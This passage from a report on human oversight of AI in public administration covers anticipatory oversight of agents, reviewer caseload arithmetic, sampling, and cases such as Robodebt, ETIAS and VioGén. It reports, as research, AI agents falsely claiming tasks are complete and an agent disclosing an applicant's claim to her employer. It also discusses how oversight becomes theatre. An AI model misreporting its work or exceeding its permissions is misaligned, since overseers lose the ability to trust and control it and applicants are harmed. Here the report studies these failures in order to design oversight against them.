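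Baum and Laux's argument is more useful as advice on how to assign work. An official who needs the system to get through her caseload is badly placed to question it. They suggest having different people carry out real-time checks, pattern analysis and legal compliance checks. In the housing office, these could be the official, an analyst who does not report to the official's manager, and an internal auditor. If one person must combine the roles, they suggest that the system show her where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

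### When an AI agent does the work

These arrangements all assume a recognisable output for someone to approve, send on or count. An AI agent pursues a goal by planning and carrying out many steps, often using other software, without asking permission for each one. An agent handling applications for housing support might search registers, ask an applicant's employer for a missing payslip, send the applicant two reminders and draft a refusal when she does not reply. The official who sees the draft can still reject it, but cannot undo the disclosure to the employer that his employee has applied for housing support.

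In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain why the usual forms of oversight struggle with AI agents. Approving every step removes the autonomy that makes an agent useful, but someone who reviews overall results may see the harm only after it has built up. Their example is an agent that manages a research group leader's correspondence. It declines each meeting for a good reason, so no single refusal would alert her, but over a week most of the declined meetings turn out to be with students who need supervision.

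They propose "anticipatory oversight", in which the person responsible sets out beforehand the conditions under which the agent may act. Their "normative agenda" has four kinds of content, which the housing office could fill in as follows:

- **Purposes:** complete each file so that an official can decide quickly, but put accuracy before speed.
- **Limits on authority:** search the population and income registers, but never contact an employer or landlord, and never close a file.
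- **Considerations:** avoid asking for documents the office already holds, and allow for applicants who struggle with official letters.
- **Triggers for handing over:** pass the file to an official if income records conflict or the applicant misses a second deadline.

The agent then works within this agenda, and the person responsible later inspects whole sequences of its actions and revises the agenda. An inspection might show, for example, that the agent asks self-employed applicants for twice as many documents as other applicants, although each request looked reasonable on its own. Officials still step in during the work when one of the triggers occurs, so anticipatory oversight supplements ordinary intervention.

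A written agenda achieves little if the agent does not follow it. Baum and colleagues want the agenda to preserve reasons and exceptions, the records to be readable against it, and revisions to take effect promptly. They describe three ways to bind the agent: shaping its dispositions, building limits into its decision process, and restricting it from outside. For an office, outside restrictions are the easiest to verify. For example, if the agent's account cannot send e-mails to employers, the office does not have to trust that the agent understood the rule against sending them.

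Current agents give reason for caution. Baum and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and colleagues that documented eleven kinds of failure in live agents, including reporting a task as complete when it was not. An inspector therefore needs to compare the agent's account with the registers and the outgoing mail. Baum and colleagues recommend postponing the use of any high-risk agent that cannot yet meet their requirements.

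They consider anticipatory oversight compatible in principle with the AI Act, but whether it is enough depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. It is also unclear whether writing such an agenda could modify the system so substantially that the deployer becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties.

Baum and colleagues also hold that the person who sets the agenda must answer for the agent's conduct even when she is not to blame. An applicant whose employer learned of her claim through a message nobody had foreseen could still demand an explanation. But their account assumes one responsible person, and they say it would need further work to cover institutions or several people who share oversight. In a public authority, a lawyer may write the limits, an IT department may set the permissions and a caseworker may receive the handovers. The authority would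 have to decide who can change the agenda and who answers to the applicant.

Baum and colleagues also warn that documented agendas and regular inspections can become "oversight theatre", giving an impression of control that nobody exercises. Until these problems are better solved, an office could let an agent search registers and prepare files but require an official to approve every outgoing message. In a file with forty steps, perhaps three would need the official's approval, including those that could not be undone.

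## Working out how many cases people can really check

Once an authority has decided where in the process officials will check cases, it still needs enough officials to check them. Neither the AI Act nor ALTAI limits the number of cases per official, so the authority has to work out the limit itself. The calculation is simple arithmetic, and the authority should do it before promising savings.

### A million decisions and 20 reviewers

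A hypothetical agency makes 1,000,000 benefit decisions a year with the help of a scoring system. A proper review takes 20 minutes, long enough for an official to open the documents, compare them with the system's output and note her reasons. A full-time reviewer has 1,600 hours a year, so she can review 4,800 cases. The agency would need about 208 reviewers to review every decision.

The agency has 20 officials, whose 32,000 working hours allow 115 seconds per decision. In that time, an official can check a name and a date of birth but cannot read three payslips and a lease. If her manager still tells her to review every case, she will sign most of them without reading them.

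How long a check takes depends on the question. In an example from the EDPS, confirming that a photograph shows a driver may take a moment, but judging whether it shows an offence takes longer. An official can quickly confirm that a payslip says €1,900, but needs more time to decide whether an unpaid wage counts as income. The agency should time experienced officials on a mixed set of files, with no queue waiting. Timing them during normal work would only measure how fast the present workload forces them to go.

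Shorter reviews are probably also worse. The EDPS cites a 2017 study by Cummings, based mainly on aviation, on how time pressure can worsen automation bias. The figure of 1,600 hours may also be too high. If training, meetings and phone calls take up a fifth of that time, the agency needs 260 reviewers instead of 208.

### Letting a filter choose the cases

Few agencies could hire 208 reviewers, so an alternative is to use software to pick out the doubtful cases. Suppose 2% of the system's outputs, or 20,000 a year, are wrong. Suppose also that a filter flags 80% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones, and officials review only what it flags.

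The filter then flags 65,000 outputs, of which 16,000 are wrong and 49,000 are right. Reviewing them takes 13.5 reviewers. Only about a quarter of the flags are justified, although the filter leaves 95% of the right outputs alone. Right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so flagging even 5% of them produces more false flags than justified ones.

Reviewers will not recognise every error in the flagged cases. If they detect 60%, they will correct 9,600 wrong decisions, and 10,400 will remain. The agency must replace this assumed detection rate with one measured in a test. Of the remaining errors, 4,000 are in cases the filter never flagged. In the other 6,400 cases, an official reviewed the file and approved the wrong decision, so the agency will truthfully tell these applicants that someone checked their case.

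Using the filter is still likely to be better than giving every case 115 seconds. The filter and the reviewers together correct 48% of all wrong decisions. To match that without a filter, the 20 reviewers would have to catch nearly half of all errors in under two minutes per file, when only one file in 50 contains one. The EDPS notes that operators become less vigilant when failures are rare. With the filter, about one file in four contains an error, which gives a reviewer more reason to look closely. But an official who has just dismissed ten false flags may dismiss the eleventh too quickly. The EDPS lists such alert fatigue among the things auditors should examine.

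In this example, false flags also make 49,000 people with correct results wait until an official reaches their file. Some may end up with a wrong result. If reviewers mistakenly change 2% of these correct results, they create 980 new errors, which offsets about a tenth of their corrections.

### Which number matters most

An agency can put its own figures into the same calculation. Let N be the number of decisions, t the review time in hours, H a reviewer's hours per year and e the share of outputs that are wrong. The filter flags a share s of the wrong outputs and a share f of the right ones. The reviewers' detection rate is d.

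- **Reviewers needed to check everything:** N × t ÷ H
- **Flagged cases:** N × [e × s + (1 − e) × f]
- **Reviewers needed to check the flagged cases:** flagged cases × t ÷ H
- **Share of flags that are justified:** e × s ÷ [e × s + (1 − e) × f]
- **Wrong decisions corrected:** N × e × s × d
- **Wrong decisions remaining:** N × e × (1 − s × d)

The table halves one weakness at a time and leaves everything else as it was.

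| Change | Flagged cases | Reviewers needed | Wrong decisions remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65,000 | 13.5 | 10,400 |
| System's error rate falls from 2% to 1% | 57,500 | 12.0 | 5,200 |
| Reviewers miss 20% of errors instead of 40% | 65,000 | 13.5 | 7,200 |
| Filter misses 10% of errors instead of 20% | 67,000 | 14.0 | 9,200 |
| Filter flags 2.5% of right outputs instead of 5% | 40,500 | 8.4 | 10,400 |
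| Review takes 10 minutes instead of 20 | 65,000 | 6.8 | 10,400, if reviewers detect as much as before |

Halving the system's own error rate helps applicants most. It prevents more wrong decisions than halving the misses of either the reviewers or the filter, and it slightly reduces the workload. False flags and review time affect the budget most, but in this calculation neither changes the number of wrong decisions. Halving the review time (last row) would halve the staff, which may tempt a manager who needs to save money, but if the shorter review lowered the detection rate from 60% to 40%, 13,600 wrong decisions would remain.

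The detection rate is probably also the figure an agency knows least about. If it were 30%, 15,200 wrong decisions would remain, and if it were 90%, only 5,600 would. An agency that has never tested its reviewers cannot tell which of these results it is getting.

Making the filter more sensitive often requires many more reviewers. To catch 95% of the wrong outputs, the filter might have to flag 15% of the right ones. The agency would then have 166,000 flags and need 35 reviewers, 21 more than before, to correct another 1,800 decisions.

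A second reviewer for every flagged case would be better value here. Under what the EDPS calls the "four-eyes principle", the second person either checks the first one's decision or assesses the case without knowing that decision. If two reviewers worked separately and each caught 60% of errors independently, together they would catch 84%. The agency would need 27 reviewers, and 6,560 wrong decisions would remain. As with biometric matches, the real gain would probably be smaller.

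The example is also optimistic in allowing the same 20 minutes for flagged cases as for any other case, because a filter that works well selects the difficult ones. If these take 30 minutes each, reviewing them occupies all 20 reviewers and leaves nobody spare for a busy month after a change in the law.

### What a random sample can find

Officials never open the files with the 4,000 errors the filter misses. To find out about these errors, the agency has to check a random sample of all cases, including those the filter didn't flag.

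Suppose an error occurs in a share p of all cases. A randomly drawn case is free of it with probability 1 − p, and n such cases are all free of it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one contains it is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. For an error that affects one case in a thousand, 3,000 cases give a chance of about 95%. Dividing 3 by p gives roughly the number of cases needed for that 95% chance, so an error that affects one case in a hundred requires about 300.

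The number of cases to check hardly depends on the total number of decisions. An agency that makes ten million decisions a year also needs to check about 3,000. A German tax office could use the formula to work out how many random returns are "enough", once it had decided how rare an error it wants to detect.

Reviewers may not recognise every error they see. If they detect only 60%, the agency needs to review about 5,000 cases for a 95% chance that someone notices an error that occurs in one case in a thousand. It also needs more than one example to estimate how common an error is. At an error rate of 2%, a sample of 3,000 contains about 60 wrong decisions, but chance alone could easily make it 45 or 75. Even with perfect reviewers, the agency could then say only that the rate is probably between 1.5% and 2.5%. To halve this margin, it would have to review four times as many cases.

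A general sample can also miss a serious problem in a small group. Suppose 5,000 of the million decisions concern foster carers, and the system gets 10% of them wrong, five times the overall rate. A sample of 3,000 would include about 15 of these decisions, one or two of them wrong. There is a one-in-five chance that it would include none of the wrong ones. If two do turn up, reviewers are unlikely to notice a pattern among the 58 or so other errors.

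The agency should therefore draw a separate sample from each group it is concerned about. Reviewing the cases of 300 foster carers would take 100 hours and find about 30 wrong decisions, far too many to be due to chance. When the agency calculates its overall error rate, it must weight these cases by their group's real share of all cases, or the rate will look too high.

Sampling measures errors well but leads to few corrections. The 3,000 cases in the general sample contain about 60 of the 20,000 wrong decisions, of which reviewers correct 36. More sampling would not change this much. After checking the flagged cases, the agency's 20 reviewers have time for another 31,000 reviews. If they used all of them on randomly chosen unflagged cases, they would see about 133 wrong decisions and correct 80. That is one correction for every 390 reviews, compared with one for every seven among the flagged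 cases.

It would be more sensible to check the general sample and 300 cases from each of ten small groups, which would take 2,000 hours. The other 30,000 hours would allow nearly 28 minutes for each flagged case. Sampling can still help many people indirectly if it reveals a pattern and the agency then reopens every case that fits it.

The EDPS accepts sampling where reviewing every decision is impractical, but cautions that sampling checks decisions only after they are made, when the harm may already have happened. People whose cases are not sampled may never learn of a mistake, particularly if the system performs badly for their group. The EDPS wants organisations to choose samples that represent different groups, check more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, use the findings to improve the system and train staff, and be open about their method.

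A sample with extra high-risk cases no longer represents the whole caseload, and one that concentrates on low-confidence outputs will tend to miss errors the system made with high confidence. The agency can avoid these problems by keeping a purely random sample and adding the high-risk cases separately. It can also publish the size and results of its samples without revealing what triggers a flag, so openness need not help fraudsters.

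### The manual caseload of ETIAS

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) is a planned EU system for screening visitors who do not need a visa. It will compare each application with police and migration databases, a watchlist and a set of screening rules. Frontex, the EU border agency, expects the system to approve about 97% of applications automatically within minutes (*ETIAS/EES*). Staff will review the remaining 3%.

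EU planners once expected 39 million visa-exempt visitors to the Schengen countries in 2020. If all of them applied for authorisation in one year and staff had to review 3 per cent of the applications, they would review 1.17 million. An authorisation lasts up to three years, so if the same people came every year, only about 13 million would apply in an average year, and staff would review 390,000. The estimate dates from before Brexit, and British visitors will also need an authorisation, so the real figures may be higher.

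The percentage is also uncertain. In the Frontex slides *ETIAS latest developments*, Vanaka (2025) expects the system to process about 95% of applications within minutes. If the other 5% all need manual review, the caseload rises by two thirds. The table assumes 20 minutes per application and 1,600 hours per reviewer, which are the figures for the invented agency, not official ETIAS figures.

| Share needing manual review | 13 million applications a year | 39 million applications a year |
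|---|---|---|
| 3% | 390,000 cases, 81 reviewers | 1,170,000 cases, 244 reviewers |
| 5% | 650,000 cases, 135 reviewers | 1,950,000 cases, 406 reviewers |

According to Frontex's *ETIAS Central Unit*, the unit that first verifies the system's hits has more than 200 staff. Only some of them check hits at any one time, because the unit works around the clock and some staff help airlines or develop the screening rules. Where needed, the unit forwards cases to national units in 30 countries, which make the final decision, so some applications will need two officials' time. Whether there are enough officials depends on how each country staffs its unit.

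Under Article 26 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018), national units may never decide automatically because an applicant matches a risk indicator, and must assess the risks individually in all cases. For two kinds of database hit, however, they must refuse, so the official can check whether the hit is correct but cannot choose the result. The system must record who assessed the risk and when each step took place, and the official must record her reasons. An auditor could use these records to estimate how many minutes officials spend on a case.

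Here too, officials never see the applications the system wrongly approves. Frontex will publish yearly figures on automatic approvals, manual approvals and refusals, which will show the size of the caseload but not how many of the system's mistakes officials caught.

False hits may also affect some groups more than others. Vanaka lists nationality and city of residence among the indicators for the screening rules. Statewatch's *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS* reports that the system's fundamental rights board gave both as examples of prohibited indicators, because they can act as proxies for race or ethnic origin. A wrongly flagged traveller may have to wait up to 30 days and could miss a funeral or a job interview. Statewatch also reports that ETIAS may use AI, though it is not yet clear how.

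All these figures are forecasts, because ETIAS has not started. Gulf News' *ETIAS pushed back again, Europe gives no new launch date* reported in August 2026 that the official website had dropped its target of late 2026, which Frontex's page still gives. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has since announced a launch in 2027, according to Kurir's *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju!*, but the Commission has not set a date. Narcity's *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe* reports that Poland expects the launch between April and June.

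### Five false matches in six

The EU already has experience with human review of a similar system. Under its directive on passenger name records, airlines send booking data to a special unit in each member state. Software compares the data with databases and with criteria the unit has set in advance, to find passengers who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. An official must review each hit individually before the unit may pass the passenger's data to the police or another authority.

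In *Ligue des droits humains*, case C-817/19, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) upheld this system but interpreted it narrowly. It cited European Commission figures for 2018 and 2019 showing that at least five out of six people the software identified were found to be false matches on individual review. At 20 minutes per review, officials would spend at least two hours for every match they confirmed.

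A filter can produce such a result even if it is very accurate for ordinary passengers. Suppose 100 of a million passengers are suspects. The filter finds 80 of them and wrongly flags 400 others, which is only 0.04% of the innocent passengers. Five out of six flags are still false. The people such systems look for are so rare that even a tiny false-flag rate can produce more false flags than correct ones.

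It is encouraging that officials rejected most of what the software reported instead of simply approving it. But the figure is based on the officials' own conclusions, so it does not show whether they were right about the people they cleared or those they passed on. It also does not cover suspects the software missed.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that, given the many false matches, the system's suitability for fighting crime essentially depends on officials verifying the results properly. Member states must give their units enough staff and equipment and lay down clear rules for the review. The units need objective criteria for deciding whether a hit is justified and free of discrimination. If the review does not yield a reasonable suspicion, the unit may not pass the result on. Lawyers can therefore argue that understaffing can be a legal defect, at least under this directive.

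The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their criteria or weights without human intervention or review. It reasoned that if the technology is opaque, an official may be unable to find out why the program flagged a passenger, which could make her review pointless. Giving officials more time for each case would not solve that problem.

A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court did not explain how many false matches would make a system disproportionate. An authority therefore cannot treat five in six as a safe standard, especially if its system affects people more severely than a passenger check does.

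### How Robodebt grew when officials stopped checking

The Australian government greatly increased the number of cases by removing most of the officials who had checked them. Before Robodebt, the welfare department already compared tax data with the income that recipients had reported, but officials used discrepancies only to decide which files to check. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment.

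The scheme's online platform started in September 2016. By the run-up to Christmas, the government was sending more than 20,000 automated debt notifications a week, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. The department now produced about as many cases in a week as its officers had previously reviewed in a year. Even at 20 minutes per case, reviewing each week's cases would have taken about 217 full-time officials.

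The planned savings depended on avoiding that work. The Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme, said the aim was to "reduce (and preferably obviate) human involvement" at the department's end, in a passage reproduced by Self-Employed Australia. Before Robodebt, officials averaged a person's annual income over the year only in limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement. Under Robodebt, the software did so automatically unless the recipient supplied other information that the department accepted. Recipients therefore had to do the checking themselves, by finding old payslips to disprove the department's figure.

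Limited staff had also forced the department to concentrate on its strongest cases. Once it could use software to pursue any discrepancy at almost no cost, it had less reason to leave out weak cases, such as those of people who had worked for only part of the year.

The EDPS reports that many of the officials still formally responsible for reviewing debt notices processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy. An agency can weaken its checks this way without deciding to. If the invented agency raised its target from 4,800 to 9,600 cases per reviewer, it would cut the time for each case to 10 minutes, even if its manual still required a thorough review.

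The Australian Government's response to the inquiry refers to 681,292 reviews in one phase of the robodebt scheme, a phase that began in early 2017. AAP's *Government agrees to robodebt inquiry recommendations* reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019.

Officials told to average incomes would have made the same mistake by hand, so more reviewers would not necessarily have made the scheme lawful. But at the old rate of 20,000 files a year, the 681,292 reviews would have taken 34 years, giving the department far more time to notice the error.

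The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended bringing staff back into the process at certain points. For example, staff should speak to a recipient before removing a vulnerability note from her file, and such notes should never expire automatically. An agency has to include the time these conversations take when it works out how many cases its staff can check.

An agency can also set its system to open only as many cases as its reviewers can finish. With 20 reviewers and 20 minutes per case, the limit would be about 1,850 cases a week. If the system found more, the agency would have to choose the strongest cases or hire more reviewers.

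## Giving reviewers the means and the authority to disagree

An official with 20 minutes to review a file may still let a wrong score through because she cannot change it, knows too little to doubt it, or expects trouble from her manager if she objects. The AI Act requires deployers to give overseers competence, training, authority and support, but it does not specify how much of each is enough.

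*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* sets out four conditions that an overseer has to meet:

- **Causal power:** she can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it.
- **Self-control:** she can decide on any of the actions open to her and carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce risks, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

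According to the paper, an official who has power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. Several people can be responsible at once, so a manager who knew of the fault and could have stopped it is also responsible.

The paper calls an overseer who meets all four conditions effective, but it treats effectiveness as a matter of degree and does not specify how much is enough in a given workplace. An authority can find out whether it has provided for the conditions by checking its software and manuals and asking its staff, but it needs a test to find out whether its reviewers then catch errors.

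### Power to change the result

The software must let an official change a result before it takes effect and correct it afterwards, and it must keep her changes. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* warns of "pseudo-options", which only seem to give the overseer influence, such as a stop button that does not work. In the housing office, an official might change a refusal to an approval, and an overnight update might then restore the refusal. Or the software might send all refusals at midnight and give her the files only ten minutes earlier.

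An auditor can find such defects by picking ten overrides and tracing each one through to the applicant's bank account. Another sign is an error that recurs even though officials report it every month, because nobody who could correct the model reads their reports.

In 2020 the British exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise students' grades based on their schools' past results. The EDPS reports that about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and that students from disadvantaged backgrounds suffered disproportionately. Ofqual's external advisory group could give advice but had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

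Lack of power may also affect how overseers see their job. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to a drone crash than those who had a meaningful choice.

### Information to judge the result

An official needs the applicant's documents, the main reasons for the score, and the system's error rate for similar applicants. She also needs to know what she can do about a wrong score and what will happen if she does. She does not need perfect knowledge, but she must understand both the subject and the software. An official who has never read a sole trader's accounts will struggle to notice that the model processed them incorrectly.

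Without this information, officials tend to repeat the score in their notes or write only "agreed". An auditor can also ask why a particular file is on an official's desk.

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters over several years and demanded large repayments. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how a risk model scored applications and passed those with the highest scores to an official for manual review. The official received no information about why the score was high. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

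An official who had known this could have objected that a foreign passport is no evidence of fraud. Instead, the official had a file marked as suspicious and had to guess why, and a missing signature can easily look like the reason. Better information would not have prevented the whole affair. The authority also reclaimed entire benefits over small mistakes, and an official who understood the score would still have had to apply that rule.

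### Freedom to act on her judgement

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* treats self-control mainly as a matter of the overseer's own state. She must be able to stay attentive, which is difficult if she is exhausted or the work is very dull. The EDPS is more concerned with whether she can override an output without fearing the consequences. An authority has to address both by providing varied work, breaks and a written rule that nobody needs permission to disagree.

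If officials lack the freedom to disagree with the scores, they may tell an auditor in private that the scores are often wrong, yet rarely change one. The override rate may also depend on who manages the office, even among offices that handle similar cases.

Poland offers a well-documented example. From 2014 to 2019, its job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles:

- **Profile I** gave access to job placement and, where justified, a few other services.
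- **Profile II** opened a wide range of help, including training and subsidised jobs, but people could lose all entitlements if they did not co-operate.
- **Profile III** freed people from the duty to look for work and took away their right to take part in regular employment programmes. The alternatives were hardly available.

In *Profiling the unemployed*, Niklas puts the shares at 2%, 65% and 33%. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* notes that people could not appeal against their profile, so a great deal depended on the adviser.

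The adviser interviewed the person and chose from fixed answers to 16 questions, while the software took the answers to eight more from its records. The software gave each answer or combination of answers between 0 and 8 points and used a secret formula to recommend a profile. The adviser could override the recommendation and had to justify her choice of profile only if she did so.

Job centre advisers changed fewer than 4% of the profiles produced by an algorithm, even though they were critical of it. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), which draws on interviews, documents and statistics, attributes their reluctance to override the algorithm partly to policy and to conditions in the job centres. The EDPS mentions excessive workloads, poor training and a lack of clear guidelines on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or even prohibited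 overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

A course on automation bias would have done little to counter a manager's ban. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that earlier research concentrated on people's cognitive limits and neglected circumstances like this one.

The low override rate also understates how often advisers disagreed. Some chose questionnaire answers that would lead the software to the profile they wanted. This may have helped the person in front of them, but the records then showed agreement and contained a false answer. Those records would have misled anyone who used them to improve the algorithm.

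Even a well-informed adviser would have had trouble judging whether a profile was correct. The ministry had adjusted the formula so that about 60% of people would fall into profile II and 20% into each of the others, later changing the targets to 70% and 15%. It had not estimated anyone's chances of finding work. The adviser was therefore checking a result that partly reflected how the ministry wanted to distribute its budget.

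AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that the government decided to scrap the system by December 2019 after criticism from campaigners, judges and a human rights watchdog.

### Intentions that fit the role

An official can have power, knowledge and freedom and still not use them to protect applicants. She may be bored, have conflicting duties, or bear ill will. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* gives the example of a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. It also warns against appointing an overseer who depends on the system's results. In the housing office, a team leader whose appraisal depends on processing times should not decide how thoroughly officials check refusals.

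Most officials mean well, but they notice what their employer measures. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, targets rewarded the volume of debt notices, which shows how an authority can turn reviewers away from protecting people. The EDPS also cites field experiments in which 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending tended to put their company's interests before fairness, even when those interests were only implicit.

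Overrides that nearly always save money are a warning sign. If officials overturned 300 of the model's approvals last year and only four of its refusals, the reason may be that the model makes most of its mistakes in applicants' favour. Checking a random sample of approvals and refusals would show whether it does.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that satisfying work could make overseers more likely to have suitable intentions, although designers cannot rule out bad ones. For an official, satisfying work might mean handling a family's case from start to finish and learning the outcome. Monotonous work can also lead people to override correct outputs to feel needed, so a high override rate does not prove that oversight is good.

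### What Spain's 95% figure can and cannot show

Spanish police use VioGén, an algorithm that estimates the risk of further violence to women who report a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the resulting risk level affects the protection the woman receives. Eticas (2022), an organisation that examines the social effects of algorithms, published an external audit of the system, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. Eticas reported that officers kept the automatic result in 95% of cases, although they could change it, and concluded that the decision was being left to an algorithm.

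The figure alone does not support such a strong conclusion. Suppose VioGén assessed 10,000 women and gave 500 of them the wrong risk level. Officers who changed exactly those 500 results would keep 95% and leave no errors. They would also keep 95% if they changed 500 correct results instead, leaving 1,000 women with the wrong risk level. The EDPS likewise accepts that high agreement may reflect trust in the tool, but questions whether officers still judge independently.

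To tell these situations apart, an auditor would need to know which results officers changed and what happened afterwards. Even then, the evidence would be hard to interpret. If police protect a woman whom the system rated at high risk and nobody attacks her, the rating may have been wrong or the protection may have worked.

Eticas also had to audit the system from outside. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports that in 2018 the interior ministry did not approve Eticas's offer of a free, confidential internal audit. Eticas instead reverse-engineered the system and interviewed women who had survived abuse. Only 35% of them knew their risk score, so most would have had difficulty challenging it.

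Other evidence does give reason to worry about how officers use VioGén's results. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that few police staff have training in gender-based violence and that some of those without it rely blindly on the software. The Star's *an algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) describes the case of Lobna Hemid in Madrid, whose risk VioGén rated as low. The police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. The same article reports that the system has reduced repeat attacks overall, so abolishing it could put other women in danger.

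In January 2025 the interior ministry introduced VioGén 2, which drops the lowest of the five earlier risk levels. A woman can still be rated "low", as Hemid was. Some victims' organisations reject that category too, because an abuser may see being reported to the police as a challenge. The reform does not make it easier for an officer without training to question a rating.

### What the official sees, and when

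An official who records her own view before she sees the score can read the file without the score influencing her, but this takes time. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* notes that making people think about a case before they decide seems to help somewhat, but also makes them accept the system less.

An office that records both the first view and the final decision can also measure the score's influence. If officials often move from a correct first view to a wrong final decision, the score is doing harm. The office could also ask for a first view in one in ten of the other files, to measure this beyond the groups the model handles worst.

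The screen should also show the evidence beside the score. If the payslips are three clicks away and the "accept" button is one, a tired official will accept the score without opening them. Showing all 40 pages at once would overload her, so the screen should first show the documents for each condition in the statute, together with the applicant's own statement. The model should not choose the pages alone, because it might select those that support its score.

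Explanations do not reliably help reviewers catch errors. The EDPS cites an experiment in which clinicians chose worse treatments when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. But it also cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance, especially on difficult tasks. In the housing office, the explanation "low score because of irregular income" would sound reasonable for a self-employed plumber, even though the model misinterprets irregular income.

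It would be more useful to tell the official what the model did not consider and how often it is wrong about people like the plumber. This warning should appear only where the risk is higher, because officials soon stop reading a warning that appears on every file. The office could also choose a model simple enough for officials to follow each step, as many scholars recommend for high-stakes decisions. If the simpler model makes more mistakes, the office has to weigh the extra mistakes against those that officials can now find.

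Agreeing and disagreeing with a score should take equal effort, unlike in the Polish software. An official who has to file a report on every override may let a doubtful score stand because she cannot put her doubt into words. It is better to ask for one or two sentences either way, naming the document that settled the matter, than to ask for no reasons at all, which would leave a refused applicant and a court with nothing to examine. At one minute per file and 20 files a day, this takes each official 20 minutes a day. Some will start pasting in the same sentence, which a simple search of the records would reveal.

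According to the EDPS, even the colours of the screen can lead people to accept a result hastily. The office should therefore avoid placing a large green "accept" button next to a small grey "change" button, and should not preselect either option.

### Second reviewers, training and targets

The EDPS considers having a second reviewer check the first one's decision particularly suitable for administrative decisions where there is time to reflect. It recommends separate assessments more for fast-moving work such as air traffic control. But separate assessments are safer for benefit refusals too, even though these are not urgent, because an official who checks her superior's decision may simply follow it. Separate assessments take longer than a quick countersignature and require a third person to settle disagreements, so the office should reserve them for refusals in groups for which the model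 performs poorly.

Training should include the system's real failures. The EDPS cites research in which people who had experienced failures during training showed less automation bias. It also describes a case in the Basque Country, where judges and police officers used a tool for predicting severe partner violence without suitable training. They often did not know how to interpret its results, and some reportedly followed them uncritically.

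When the housing office trains its staff on closed files, it should mix wrong scores with correct ones, since officials who see only wrong scores may learn to distrust all of them. It also has to replace the files when the supplier updates the model, or officials will keep looking for the old version's mistakes.

Finally, managers should not set a target for how often officials override the model. A low target discourages officials from correcting errors, and a high one encourages them to change correct results. Managers can instead re-examine a sample of each official's decisions, including those that agreed with the model. They should not punish an official for a reasoned override that later proves wrong, but they should look into repeated overrides without good reasons, which could be a sign of prejudice.

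Without individual volume targets, files may pile up. The office can set a waiting-time limit for the team as a whole and respond to a growing queue by hiring staff or simplifying forms, instead of asking each official to read faster.

### A reviewer's role in a benefits office

The hypothetical housing office could put these choices into a specification for the officials who assess applications that the model did not approve:

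| Part of the role | What the office lays down |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The reviewer finds out whether the applicant meets the conditions in the statute. She has no duty to defend the model. |
| Caseload | She handles at most 20 files a day, including some with high scores that the office has not marked as such. She may take longer over a difficult file. |
| Evidence | She sees the payslips, the lease and the applicant's statement beside the score, with the model's error rate for similar applicants. She may phone the applicant. |
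| First view | For self-employed applicants and one in ten other files, she records a provisional decision before the software shows the score. |
| Powers | She can approve or refuse, set the score aside, and correct a decision after the letter has gone out. She needs no manager's permission. |
| Reasons | She writes one or two sentences for every decision, whether or not she agrees with the score, and names the document she relied on. |
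| Second reviewer | If she would refuse a self-employed applicant, a colleague assesses the file without knowing her view. A third official settles any disagreement. |
| Training | She practises on closed files with right and wrong scores before she starts, and again after each update of the model. |
| Faults in the system | She can ask the duty manager to suspend scoring. The manager must answer in writing on the same day. |
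| Protection | The office does not penalise her for a reasoned override, even if an appeal body later takes a different view. |
| Appraisal | Her manager re-examines a random sample of her decisions. Neither her number of files nor her override rate counts towards her appraisal. |
| Feedback | Each month she learns the outcome of appeals against her decisions and what the office did about the faults she reported. |
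| Records | The software stores her first view, the score, her final decision and her reasons, and gives auditors access to all of them. |

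## Testing whether reviewers catch the system's errors

An office can give its reviewers time, information and authority and still not know whether they catch wrong scores. To find out, it has to show them scores it already knows are wrong and count how many they catch. Experiments with recommendation systems give good reason to do this before launch, because people often follow bad advice, reject good advice, or do both.

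### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy to find out whether human oversight prevents discrimination. The researchers work with the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service.

The researchers first had 528 other people play the applicants. Each applicant added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, then received a loan of 100 points that grew to 300 and decided how much to pay back. The researchers therefore knew how well each applicant would perform as an "employee" or "borrower".

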